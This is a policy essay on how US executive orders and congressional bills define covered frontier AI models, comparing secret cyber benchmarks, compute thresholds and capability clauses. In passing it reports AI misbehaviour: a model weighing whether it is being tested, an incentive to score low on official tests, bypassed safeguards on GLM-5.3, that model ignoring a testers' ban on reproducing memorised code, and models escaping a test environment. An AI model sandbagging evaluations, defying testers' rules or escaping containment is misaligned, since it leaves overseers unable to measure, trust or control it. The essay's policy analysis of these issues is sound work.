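On 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Mythos and Fable by name, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which selects AI models by what they can do. It directs officials to test models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to call any model that reaches a certain level a "covered frontier model". Both the test and the level are secret. Developers can let the government examine a covered model before they release it, but the order doesn't require this. Some members of Congress want binding rules instead, and several of the definitions proposed there go back to using training compute.

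### From benchmark to trusted partners

The order, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up a process with five steps:

1. Officials from the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified benchmark of cyber capability.
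2. They set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA's director decides, after consulting the president's cyber and science advisers, the director of CISA and others.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners".
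5. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The partners get the model early so that they can protect critical infrastructure, which includes hospitals, banks and utilities.

A model is covered only when someone in government designates it, and the order is unclear about who does so. It directs officials to set the threshold and then assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director, which could mean setting the threshold or deciding whether each model meets it. The law firm Wilson Sonsini, on its blog WSGR Data Advisor, interprets it as the latter and points out that this leaves the decision to a national security agency instead of a civilian regulator such as the Commerce Department.

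Testing capability directly avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold. A distilled model that took little compute to train would qualify if it scored high enough, while a huge but mediocre model would not. Officials can also replace the test when models outgrow it, and can move the threshold without a vote in Congress or a public consultation. The EU's and the American states' thresholds are harder to change. But the benchmark measures only cyber capability, so it would miss a model that was dangerous only in biology.

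The 30-day limit applies only to the time before the developer's planned release to trusted partners. The order doesn't limit how long those partners can have the model to themselves, so the public could wait much longer than a month. According to WSGR Data Advisor, earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days.

### What counts as "state-of-the-art"?

Officials had until 1 August to define a covered frontier model, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In August the White House went through its voluntary framework with AI companies in staff-level meetings, but it did not plan to publish the document. Axios' *Scoop* cites people briefed on those meetings, who said the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define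 "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk.

If this account is right, the framework covers only state-of-the-art models, a standard that rises whenever a developer releases a better model. The order's threshold is a level of ability that stays the same until officials change it. Suppose that a model in August 2026 can break into a typical hospital's network, and that this puts it above the NSA's threshold. A year later, several closed models are far better. A new model that only matches the old one could still break into any hospital that had not improved its defences, so it would still be above the threshold. But it would not be state-of-the-art, and the framework would exclude it for that alone because its conditions are joined with "and".

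Officials could avoid this conflict by treating the NSA's threshold as the definition of "state-of-the-art". They may have agreed on something like this in private, but the people who spoke to Axios did not describe any such agreement.

There is a reasonable case for a rising standard. The review is meant to give defenders a head start on attackers, and a model no better than those already on sale gives attackers little they don't have. Reviewing it would also occupy specialists who could be testing something new. But this reasoning holds only if defenders made good use of the earlier head start. Falling prices also weaken the case, because a model that matches last year's best at a tenth of the cost puts the same attack within reach of many more people.

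The EU's AI Act also has a rising standard, but backs it with a compute threshold. The American framework seems to have no such number. Axios' sources expected it to leave out many companies with less advanced systems. That was probably intended, but a company near the boundary would have to guess or ask whether it was covered.

The framework is more precise about how to handle models than about which ones to review. During the 30 days, the models would stay in high-security environments, with limits on which employees could use them and detailed logs of their use. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, with no single office in charge. The White House also reportedly encouraged companies to submit models close to public release instead of early versions. Testing these later versions is more realistic because further training can change what a model does. But developers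 would then learn of serious problems after they had planned the launch, when a fix or delay is most expensive.

### The exclusion of open models

A developer makes a model open by publishing its weights, so anyone can download and run it on their own computers. The August framework does not cover open models. According to Axios, it also says that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release.

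That statement is easy to defend, because no agency can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it, and trying to restrict it would mostly burden users who obey the law. Government staff can also download and test a released open model without the developer's permission.

Excluding open models from review before release is much harder to defend. The developer of a closed model can strengthen its safeguards later or shut it down, as Anthropic did in June. The developer of an open model can do neither for copies that others hold, so a review could change what people get only in the weeks before release. Without a review, attackers also get the model on the same day as the hospitals and banks that the order was meant to help.

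Excluding open models changes the result only if one is as capable as the best closed models, which is when a review would be most useful. If open models trail the best closed ones, they would rarely count as state-of-the-art, and the capability test would already leave them out. Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act similarly exempts alcohol, even though alcohol plainly affects the mind. But Parliament put its exemptions in a published law, so anyone can read and dispute them.

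The administration may have had practical reasons. Foreign developers of open models probably wouldn't give them to the NSA, so a voluntary review would mainly reach American developers, putting them at a disadvantage. Staged release is also harder for an open developer than a closed one, because a single trusted partner could leak the weights. Both are reasons to expect less from a review of open models, but neither justifies denying American developers the option.

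The exclusion also creates a timing problem, because a model is neither open nor closed before its release. Whether the framework covers it depends on what the developer plans to do. A company could avoid a review by announcing that it will publish the weights, and later decide to keep them private. This is unlikely to happen often, since the leading closed developers earn their money by keeping their weights private and would find it awkward to explain the change to the White House. A company that publishes some models and sells access to others could do this more easily.

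### Is the secrecy worth it?

Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder to cheat. A developer that can see the tasks can train its model to do well on them, or to fail them if it wants to avoid attention. A good test of hacking might also contain real vulnerabilities that nobody has fixed, and publishing those would help the attackers the order is meant to stop.

The disadvantage of a secret benchmark is that a developer can't work out for itself whether its model qualifies. WSGR Data Advisor notes that the order does not define "advanced cyber capabilities", provides for sharing test results only "as appropriate" and sets no deadline for answering a developer's question. A company planning a launch might therefore wait for a decision without knowing when it will come or what it will depend on. The same company can tell from its own training records whether its model meets California's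 compute threshold.

A company would also struggle to contest the decision. It cannot show that its model falls below a threshold it has never seen, and the order, like most executive orders, creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. The designation procedure in the EU's AI Act is slow and untested, but a developer can read its seven criteria and argue about them.

Most of the protection against cheating comes from hiding the tasks, so the government could publish more about the benchmark without losing that protection. Examination boards publish a syllabus but keep the questions secret until the day of the exam. The NSA could similarly describe the abilities it tests, such as finding an unknown flaw in a common operating system, and roughly how well a model must do. Developers could then write their own tests and fairly estimate how their models would perform. The NSA might object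 that this would show foreign governments what it fears most. It could do some harm, but probably not much, because cybersecurity companies already discuss publicly which attacks worry them.

The secrecy puts outsiders at a greater disadvantage than developers. After the June order, members of Congress asked whether the government had held all developers to the same standard. A single benchmark for every closed model would be a good answer to the complaint that Commerce had singled out Anthropic. But if the scores, the threshold and the framework all stay secret, outsiders can't check that officials apply the benchmark equally.

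The review is voluntary, so a developer that stays out breaks no law. If companies can also refuse it in practice, the secrecy and the other faults are minor.

### How voluntary is the review?

Participation is still voluntary on paper. The order specifies that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues point out in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that in this respect it resembles the testing promises that the Biden White House obtained from leading developers in 2023.

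But a company can have good reasons to join a process it is legally free to refuse. Writing for the law firm Skadden in June, Levi and colleagues found no penalty for staying out, but thought that companies that did so might be at a disadvantage when seeking government contracts or a place among the trusted partners. Officials also have other powers. WSGR Data Advisor notes that the ban on mandatory licensing does not mention export controls, and considers a covered frontier model a strong candidate for them. Asking the NSA about a model could therefore give officials a reason to restrict it. Staying out is also risky, because Commerce showed in June that it could restrict a model without any benchmark.

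The administration became more involved in the autumn. On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", having met the heads of the largest AI companies the week before (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Trump told it to coordinate the government's dealings with technology companies, infrastructure providers, consumers and public-interest groups (The News International, *'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026), which sounds like a consultative role.

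Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that by December the Force had given frontier developers until the 31st to hire external safety auditors. They also write that a new Senate bill requiring approval before release would "in effect" formalise the administration's current approach. The remark about the bill is a passing comment in a newsletter, with no example of a model that officials refused to approve, so it is weak evidence that approval has become compulsory.

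It does fit how OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request in June. A leading American developer can probably still refuse a review without breaking the law, but doing so would be a serious commercial risk. The secret threshold matters to such a company almost as much as a legal one would, and the company has fewer ways to challenge it.

### Three bills and their powers

Three bills in Congress would give federal oversight a basis in law. Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, which she and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have drafted the SAFE AI Act, the only one of the three with formal support from both parties. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service.

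Hashim and colleagues explain that all three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws. FRONTIER is the mildest and has no binding federal safety standards. MONITOR would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. SAFE would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. The Commerce Secretary could then stop a release that seemed too dangerous.

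SAFE would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to stay within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and to maintain meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think the oversight requirement would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research.

The stronger a regulator's powers, the more it matters which models they apply to. If FRONTIER covered a harmless model by mistake, the developer would mostly face unnecessary paperwork, but the same mistake under MONITOR could delay a product until the government approved it.

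### Back to counting operations

The July version of FRONTIER, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), defined a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting the original training run and any later substantial modification. A frontier developer was anyone who had trained such a model or started to. California, New York and Illinois use nearly the same definition, so a company could have used one calculation for both state and federal law.

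The *FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) separated the question of which models it covered from the question of how much risk was acceptable. It called a developer's precautions acceptable if they ensured that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Nobody can calculate that in advance, but a developer would have known from its compute whether it had to try. A crude compute threshold is a sensible way to decide who must make that assessment, provided that it doesn't miss the dangerous models.

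According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Trahan's November revision added minimum federal standards that states may exceed and a new category of catastrophic risk from AI systems that improve themselves. Neither addition concerns which models count as frontier models, though the 10<sup>26</sup> figure is certain only for the July version.

Other federal proposals from 2025 and 2026 show how far apart the possible definitions are.

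| Proposal | What it would cover |
|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Models trained on more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | Models trained on more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including later modifications |
| Senate negotiators' plan, September 2026 | Models with the most advanced capabilities |
| Draft linked to Anthropic, September 2026 | A threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations and a test of $500 million in revenue |

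*Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes the last of these. The draft uses the EU's compute threshold, which is a tenth of the one in the state laws, and the same revenue figure as the states. If a developer had to meet both tests, the draft would cover many more of the large companies' models than FRONTIER's July definition, but would leave out a start-up with an equally powerful model.

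The Senate plan sets no numerical threshold. Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*, writes that it would apply to models with the most advanced capabilities, and that Reuters identified Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that have them. Without a test, readers tend to take "most advanced" to mean a short list of well-known companies, and a newcomer with an equally capable model might not think the law applied to it. Unlike the executive order, the plan would let a company challenge a blocked release in federal court.

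### Who could change the definition?

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's 2025 bill would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports. A joint resolution, like a new law, has to pass both houses and normally needs the president's signature. The Secretary's role would be much like that of the state officials who can only advise their legislatures.

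The executive order goes to the other extreme, since the NSA director can apparently change the threshold without telling the public. Congress could choose something in between, such as letting the new Commerce regulator revise the threshold after public consultation. Congress would have to grant that power expressly, or developers could challenge any new figure in court.

Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as "built to adapt as the technology changes" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. The announcement does not define a frontier model or name an official who could revise the definition. Beyer adds that the sponsors are still asking experts for advice on the text. Hashim and colleagues compare the three bills by the powers they would create, but do not give the bills' definitions either.

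The powers in each bill limit how it can define the models it covers. SAFE's evaluators would test a model before its developer used it internally, so the developer would have to know that the law applied before the evaluators had measured anything. The bill therefore needs a criterion that a developer can know earlier, such as compute or a prediction of performance like the one California tried in 2024. MONITOR would require a licence just before release, so a capability test could work there if developers could see the standard or get a quick ruling. The NSA's secret threshold would suit MONITOR poorly, because a company could break the law without any way of knowing that it needed a licence.

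SAFE's timetable would add to the difficulty, because most of the bill would take effect 18 months after enactment, Hashim and colleagues report. If better algorithms continue to halve the compute needed for a given capability every nine months, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations when the law passes would take about 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> by the time the rules apply. A compute threshold set at enactment would then be four times too high to catch the models Congress had in mind. The Commerce Secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately, so for the first year and a half the government would again deal with dangerous models one at a time.

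## Four scope rules tested on the models of late 2026

Suppose the Commerce Department had used a different kind of rule on 12 June 2026, the day it restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5 by name. Which of the models that companies released over the next six months would it have covered? The test below is the author's own. It uses published scores, takes Mythos 5 as the reference and compares four rules:

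1. A list that names Mythos 5 and Fable 5.
2. A self-executing clause that covers any model at least as capable as Mythos 5, from the day of its release.
3. The same clause, but officials must first decide that the model qualifies, which takes them six months.
4. A threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> training operations, as in California, New York and Illinois.

The six months are an assumption, and an optimistic one given how long some drugs have waited for a listing.

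### Scores for Mythos 5 and its successors

The two capability clauses need a measure. The research group Epoch AI publishes one, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks on a single scale. Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scores 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

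Fable 5 scored 162.5 in Epoch's data of 1 September. The data don't include Mythos 5, but the two share an underlying model, so the score can be used for both. It may be slightly too low, since Fable 5's safeguards block the tasks in a programming benchmark on which Mythos 5 scored at least 84 percent, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

The reference score also changes, because Epoch recalculates all its scores together as new results come in. Lee reported scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that these had risen to 169 and 166 by 23 October. If Fable 5 gained as much, the reference score is now about 165.

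| Model and release date | ECI score | List of names | At least as capable | Same clause, six-month decision | 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, 9 November | 174 | Missed, unless the names include later versions | Caught | Late (May 2027) | Probably caught |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, mid-November | About 174 | Missed | Caught | Late (May 2027) | Probably caught |
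| GPT-6.2 Sol, mid-November | Unknown | Missed | Probably caught | Late (May 2027) | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra, by early September | 169 | Missed | Caught | Late (by March 2027) | Probably caught |
| Gemini 4 Argon, 13 October | 166 | Missed | Probably caught | Late (April 2027) | Probably caught |
| Muse Wonder, 12 October | Unknown | Missed | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| GLM-5.3, late August | Unknown | Missed | Probably missed | Probably missed | Unknown |

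The figure for Fable 5.2 comes from Epoch's newsletter of 11 November, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with it. The best evidence for GPT-6.2 Sol comes from another tester, Artificial Analysis, which reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's overall score at about 15 percent of the cost per task.

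Meta's Muse Wonder is the hardest to place. It scored 44 on Artificial Analysis's index, against 65 for Fable 5.2, but no accepted method converts those scores into ECI points. On Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of tax work, Muse Wonder passed 6 percent of its attempts. That was better than GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, which both score above the reference on the ECI, and worse than Fable 5.1.

GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, represents the open-weight models. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, scored 152 in June. To equal Fable 5, GLM-5.3 would have had to improve on that score by more than 10 points in about two months. The leading models have lately taken about nine months to gain that much.

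### What each rule would have covered

The list does worst because it covers no other company's models, and it covers Anthropic's own successors only if "Fable" and "Mythos" refer to the whole series. It had already failed by 23 June, eleven days after the order, when Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that OpenAI had made its GPT-5.5-Cyber model more capable and that it beat Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. When Anthropic announced an earlier version, Mythos Preview, in April, it estimated that competitors would need six to eighteen months to match that model's cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). An official who believed that estimate could reasonably have expected a list of names to last until the autumn.

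The self-executing clause does best, covering three of the seven entries clearly and two more probably. But it would not have covered GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 161.1, even though the administration had asked OpenAI to limit its release. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did better than Mythos 5 when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested them in simulated attacks on computer networks. A clause based on general ability would therefore have excluded a model for being slightly worse on average, although it was better at the dangerous task.

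If each decision took six months, the same clause would have covered no models by 5 December, because even a model released on the day of the order would have had another week to wait. If progress continues at 14 points a year, a model that leads at release will be about seven points behind the best model by the time officials decide on it, and its developer will probably have replaced it. Anthropic, for example, released Fable 5 in June and had released both Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 by early November.

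The delay is also about as long as open-weight developers need to catch up. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares GLM-5.3 with closed models on a cyber version of Epoch's index. CAISI, the US government's testing body, found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that GLM-5.2's cyber abilities were similar to those of a closed model released four months before it. So by the time officials had listed a closed model for its hacking abilities, anyone might be able to download a comparable one. The 1961 drug treaty's power of provisional control was meant for this kind of delay, and an AI law with a clause that depends on officials' decisions would need a similar power.

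### How the compute threshold has aged

The compute column is mostly guesswork, because the developers don't seem to publish the figures, but the guesses are fair for the flagship models. In 2024 a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations cost more than $100 million. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Much of that must go to serving customers, but a run that once seemed exceptional now costs about 1 percent of that total, or less if computing has become cheaper.

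Cheaper models such as GPT-6.2 Sol are harder to judge. A low cost per task suggests a smaller or more efficient model, but it doesn't show how much compute OpenAI used to train the model or whether OpenAI distilled it from a larger one.

The threshold no longer tracks capability closely. Grok 3, the first model above it, scores 139 on Epoch's index. OpenAI's cheap GPT-5 nano, the smallest of its GPT-5 models, overtook Grok 3 within six months, scoring 141 in August 2025. GLM-5.2 scored 152 in June 2026, but the threshold may not cover it or GLM-5.3, since Chinese developers have fewer advanced chips and could well have stayed below the threshold. If they did, the rule is both overinclusive and underinclusive by a wide margin.

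The threshold still works tolerably well for identifying companies that train very large models, but it can no longer identify the models that resemble Mythos 5.

### A fixed score or a moving frontier?

The clause in the test uses Mythos 5's ability in June 2026 as a fixed standard, and models are quickly meeting it. In mid-August, Fable 5 still had the highest score in Epoch's data. By 23 October, five other models had scored 166 or higher: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon.

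These are expensive models from rich companies, but they won't be the only ones for long. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that cost $10 with a model of Mythos 5's ability in June 2026 would cost 77 cents a year later and 6 cents the year after. Such estimates vary a lot. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study that found an annual fall of 24.5-fold on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on another. Even at the slower rate, the $10 task would cost about $1 after two years.

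Hardware requirements fall as well. In a review of its 2025 work, Epoch AI found that the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. If that still holds, the clause could cover models on gaming computers by mid-2027. A licensing rule that one company could obey in June 2026 would then apply to thousands of people who have never heard of it.

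The clause would be too broad in one sense, since it would cover ordinary products that nobody considers frontier models. But a cheap model that can break into networks is no less dangerous than an expensive one.

Lawmakers could instead use a moving standard, such as covering every model within five points of the current best. The cutoff would have been 157.5 in June and 169 after Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November. Mythos 5 itself would have fallen below the cutoff within five months, even if Epoch's recalculations had raised its score to 165, and so would Gemini 4 Argon.

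GLM-5.3 was never at the general frontier, so a moving standard would probably never have covered it. Yet *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) found that the model built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to get around the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but their result fits what is known about open weights in general.

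The argument for dropping older models from the rules is that defenders have had a head start, which AISI calls preparation time. But Lee's experiment succeeded exactly where users had not yet received the fix. A moving standard drops a model when a competitor improves on it, whether or not defenders are ready. A fixed standard with a yearly review would at least require someone to check whether they are.

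### Can anyone measure "similar capability"?

The clause in the test covers models that are "at least as capable" as Mythos 5. Many proposals would say "similar" instead, and the difference is large. Epoch publishes a 90 percent confidence interval with each score, which for Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8. In Epoch's data to mid-August, the number of other models that count as similar depends on how one uses these intervals:

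| Meaning of "similar to Fable 5" | Other models covered |
|---|---|
| A score of at least 162.5 | 0 |
| An interval that includes 162.5 | 3 |
| An interval that overlaps Fable 5's | 10 |

All three readings are defensible. The widest one covers GPT-5.3 Codex, which came out in February and scored six points lower than Fable 5. A court would choose between the readings after the event, much as American juries choose between the conflicting testimony of chemists.

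A single test gives no firmer answer, because the result depends on how it is run. ARC-AGI-3 measures reasoning with interactive puzzles. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes the test's organisers as confirming that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent with the standard setup and 100 percent with one adapted for OpenAI's models. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent with the standard setup. OpenAI's model is therefore about nine points behind on the standard setup, or 21 points ahead if its adapted score is used. The software company MindStudio, writing about the earlier GPT-6 Astra, thinks the adapted setup is not unfair in itself, because it lets the model keep its reasoning from one step to the next, which OpenAI's products may normally do anyway. But comparing scores from different setups is misleading.

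A law about dangerous abilities should probably use the setup that gets the best results, since attackers will look for it, although nobody can be sure of having found it.

The ranking also depends on the subject. GPT-6 Astra led Epoch's general index in Lee's analysis and set a record in mathematics, but scored 164 in software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167. Artificial Analysis (2026) put Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 ahead of GPT-6 Astra on a private test of office work. Two months later, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 206 tasks from 11 fields. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but called it bad at software engineering.

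Picking one field, such as cybersecurity, removes this difficulty but not the others. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a benchmark of known security flaws, and beat Fable 5. On the cyber version of Epoch's index, GLM-5.3 scored 160, below Mythos Preview's 165, though Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores rest on only a few tests. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 realistic attack scenarios, and the model completed three at least once. A regulator could use the first result to cover GLM-5.3 and the second to leave it out, while the third doesn't clearly support either.

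Some of these scores also measure memory. Irregular examined GLM-5.3's successful attempts to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code, and found that code remembered from training had contributed to roughly 80 percent of them (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). The model repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when the testers forbade it. Irregular had seen closed models rely on remembered code too, so the problem affects both sides of a comparison, though not necessarily equally.

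The tests themselves change. In June Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced a corrected version of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, after an audit found errors in 42 percent of them. The models' ranking stayed similar, but all the scores rose. A law that set a pass mark on the old version would have covered more models after the correction, although none had improved. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes the more familiar problem that models outgrow static cyber tests within months.

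Safeguards can also affect a model's score. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are one model, so a test of the underlying model must give them the same score. A test of the finished products would score Fable 5.2 lower, because it refuses many of the tasks in a cyber benchmark. The first test measures what a thief or a careless insider could do with the model, while the second is closer to measuring what an ordinary customer can do. A clause that doesn't specify which test it means could control Mythos 5.2 but not Fable 5.2, or treat the two alike.

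Finally, a model may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested. The tests measured the model's behaviour rather than its capabilities, and the figure doesn't show that it hid any ability. But a capability clause would give developers a reason to prefer models that score low on the official test, and a model that recognises the test could more easily score low on it.

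The measurements are still good enough to detect large differences. The top of GLM-5.2's interval is 154, more than five points below the bottom of Fable 5's, and few experts would dispute which model is more capable. No current index can settle close cases. A legislature could deal with these by specifying the tester, the setup and the state of the safeguards, and by treating a score near the threshold as a reason to examine the model further rather than as proof that the law applies.

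### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they would use perplexity, a measure suggested by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity can be measured without exam questions.

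Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each token, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub> and so on up to p<sub>N</sub> are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, its perplexity is:

(p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × … × p<sub>N</sub>)<sup>−1/N</sup>

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options each time. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

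This score has advantages as a legal measure. It is continuous and never reaches a ceiling, as scores on multiple-choice tests do. A developer can calculate it during training, before the model can use tools or hold a conversation, which SB 1047's drafters would have liked. A regulator could test every model on the same unpublished text. Because the score measures the underlying model, it would treat Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 alike.

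Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that developers can easily game it, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results.

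The first objection is the most serious for a similarity clause. Much recent progress has come from teaching models to reason and to work through long tasks, and a model can get far better at these without getting better at predicting the next word of a news article. Two models with equal perplexity could therefore differ greatly in their ability to attack a network. The third objection follows from the first, because companies would work on whatever isn't counted toward the limit. American officials had the same trouble with their export threshold for supercomputers.

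Gaming the score seems a smaller problem, at least under supervision. A developer could make its released model slightly worse at predicting text while keeping its useful skills, but a regulator that asked for the score from the end of pre-training would be harder to fool. The two companies also have a commercial interest in which measure is chosen, since any measure will apply to some developers sooner than others. On the merits, Kaplan has the better argument against using perplexity alone. Perplexity could still serve as an early warning, as Heim and Koessler recommend for compute.

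### A molecule stays the same

Many of these difficulties don't arise in drug control, because an AI model can change, unlike a molecule. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 149 on Epoch's index when it came out in April 2026. An August version with only a date added to its name scored 155, a bigger gain than the leading models usually make in four months. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports AISI's finding, from repeated tests of Mythos, that abilities can also improve within a version.

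A similarity clause is more workable for AI models than for drugs because models' general ability rises fairly steadily from one generation to the next, which gives "at least as capable" a rough meaning. Chemists can't rank drugs on a comparable scale. LSD is neither more nor less of a drug than amphetamine, for example, and the 1961 treaty's officials had to argue about the kind of resemblance as well as the degree.

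Published model weights are also easier to copy than drugs. Every dose of a drug has to come from a factory or a laboratory, so police can still reduce the supply after the drug has spread, and a late listing does some good. A late listing does very little against an open-weight model because nobody can recall published weights.

The makers of AI models are also easier to find than the makers of new drugs, who can work in small laboratories hidden from the authorities. The companies at the AI frontier are few, well known and keen to announce their products. Z.ai warned on 14 August that GLM-5.3 was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and delayed publishing the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its controls. Baptista and Chen quote an observer who took this as a sign that Chinese practices were becoming more sophisticated. A regulator could have acted in those two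 weeks if it had had authority over the company.

### Regulating the developer

Since there are so few developers and their models change so often, a law could apply to the company instead of the model. The revenue tests in California, New York and Illinois partly do this, but they apply only to companies that have already trained a model above the compute threshold. A law based entirely on the company would drop the model test and might, for instance, cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on computing for AI.

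In the worked test, such a rule would cover Anthropic from the first day, and almost certainly OpenAI, Google and Meta. It wouldn't matter whether Mythos 5.2 is a new model, how Muse Wonder compares with Fable 5 or how many operations went into GPT-6.2 Sol. The rule would also apply to unreleased models that a company uses internally, including any like the ones that escaped from OpenAI's test environment in July. This is the better basis for duties that belong to a company anyway, such as protecting its weights from theft, reporting incidents or telling the government about the next model.

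A scope rule based on spending is weak mostly in marginal cases. Z.ai might spend too little to be covered, and American or European officials would have trouble collecting fines from it even if it were. A small firm that removes the safeguards from GLM-5.3 would not be covered. A laboratory that distils a stronger model cheaply might not be either, and such laboratories are the developers most likely to produce a capable model on a small budget.

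A spending threshold also becomes outdated. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, so a $1 billion threshold would not have covered it then. It now spends at a rate of close to $40 billion a year, far above that threshold, and many companies that build nothing dangerous may soon cross it too. Lawmakers would have to adjust the amount, but audited accounts are much easier to check than benchmark scores.

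The larger limitation of regulating developers is that some restrictions have to apply to a particular model. The Commerce Department wanted to block foreigners' access to Mythos 5, not to everything Anthropic sells. Before officials can require an export licence, delay a release or ban the publication of weights, somebody has to decide which model is dangerous enough to restrict. Regulating developers can make that decision faster and better informed, because the company would already have to give the government its test results. But it doesn't settle how to describe the model once officials have decided to act.
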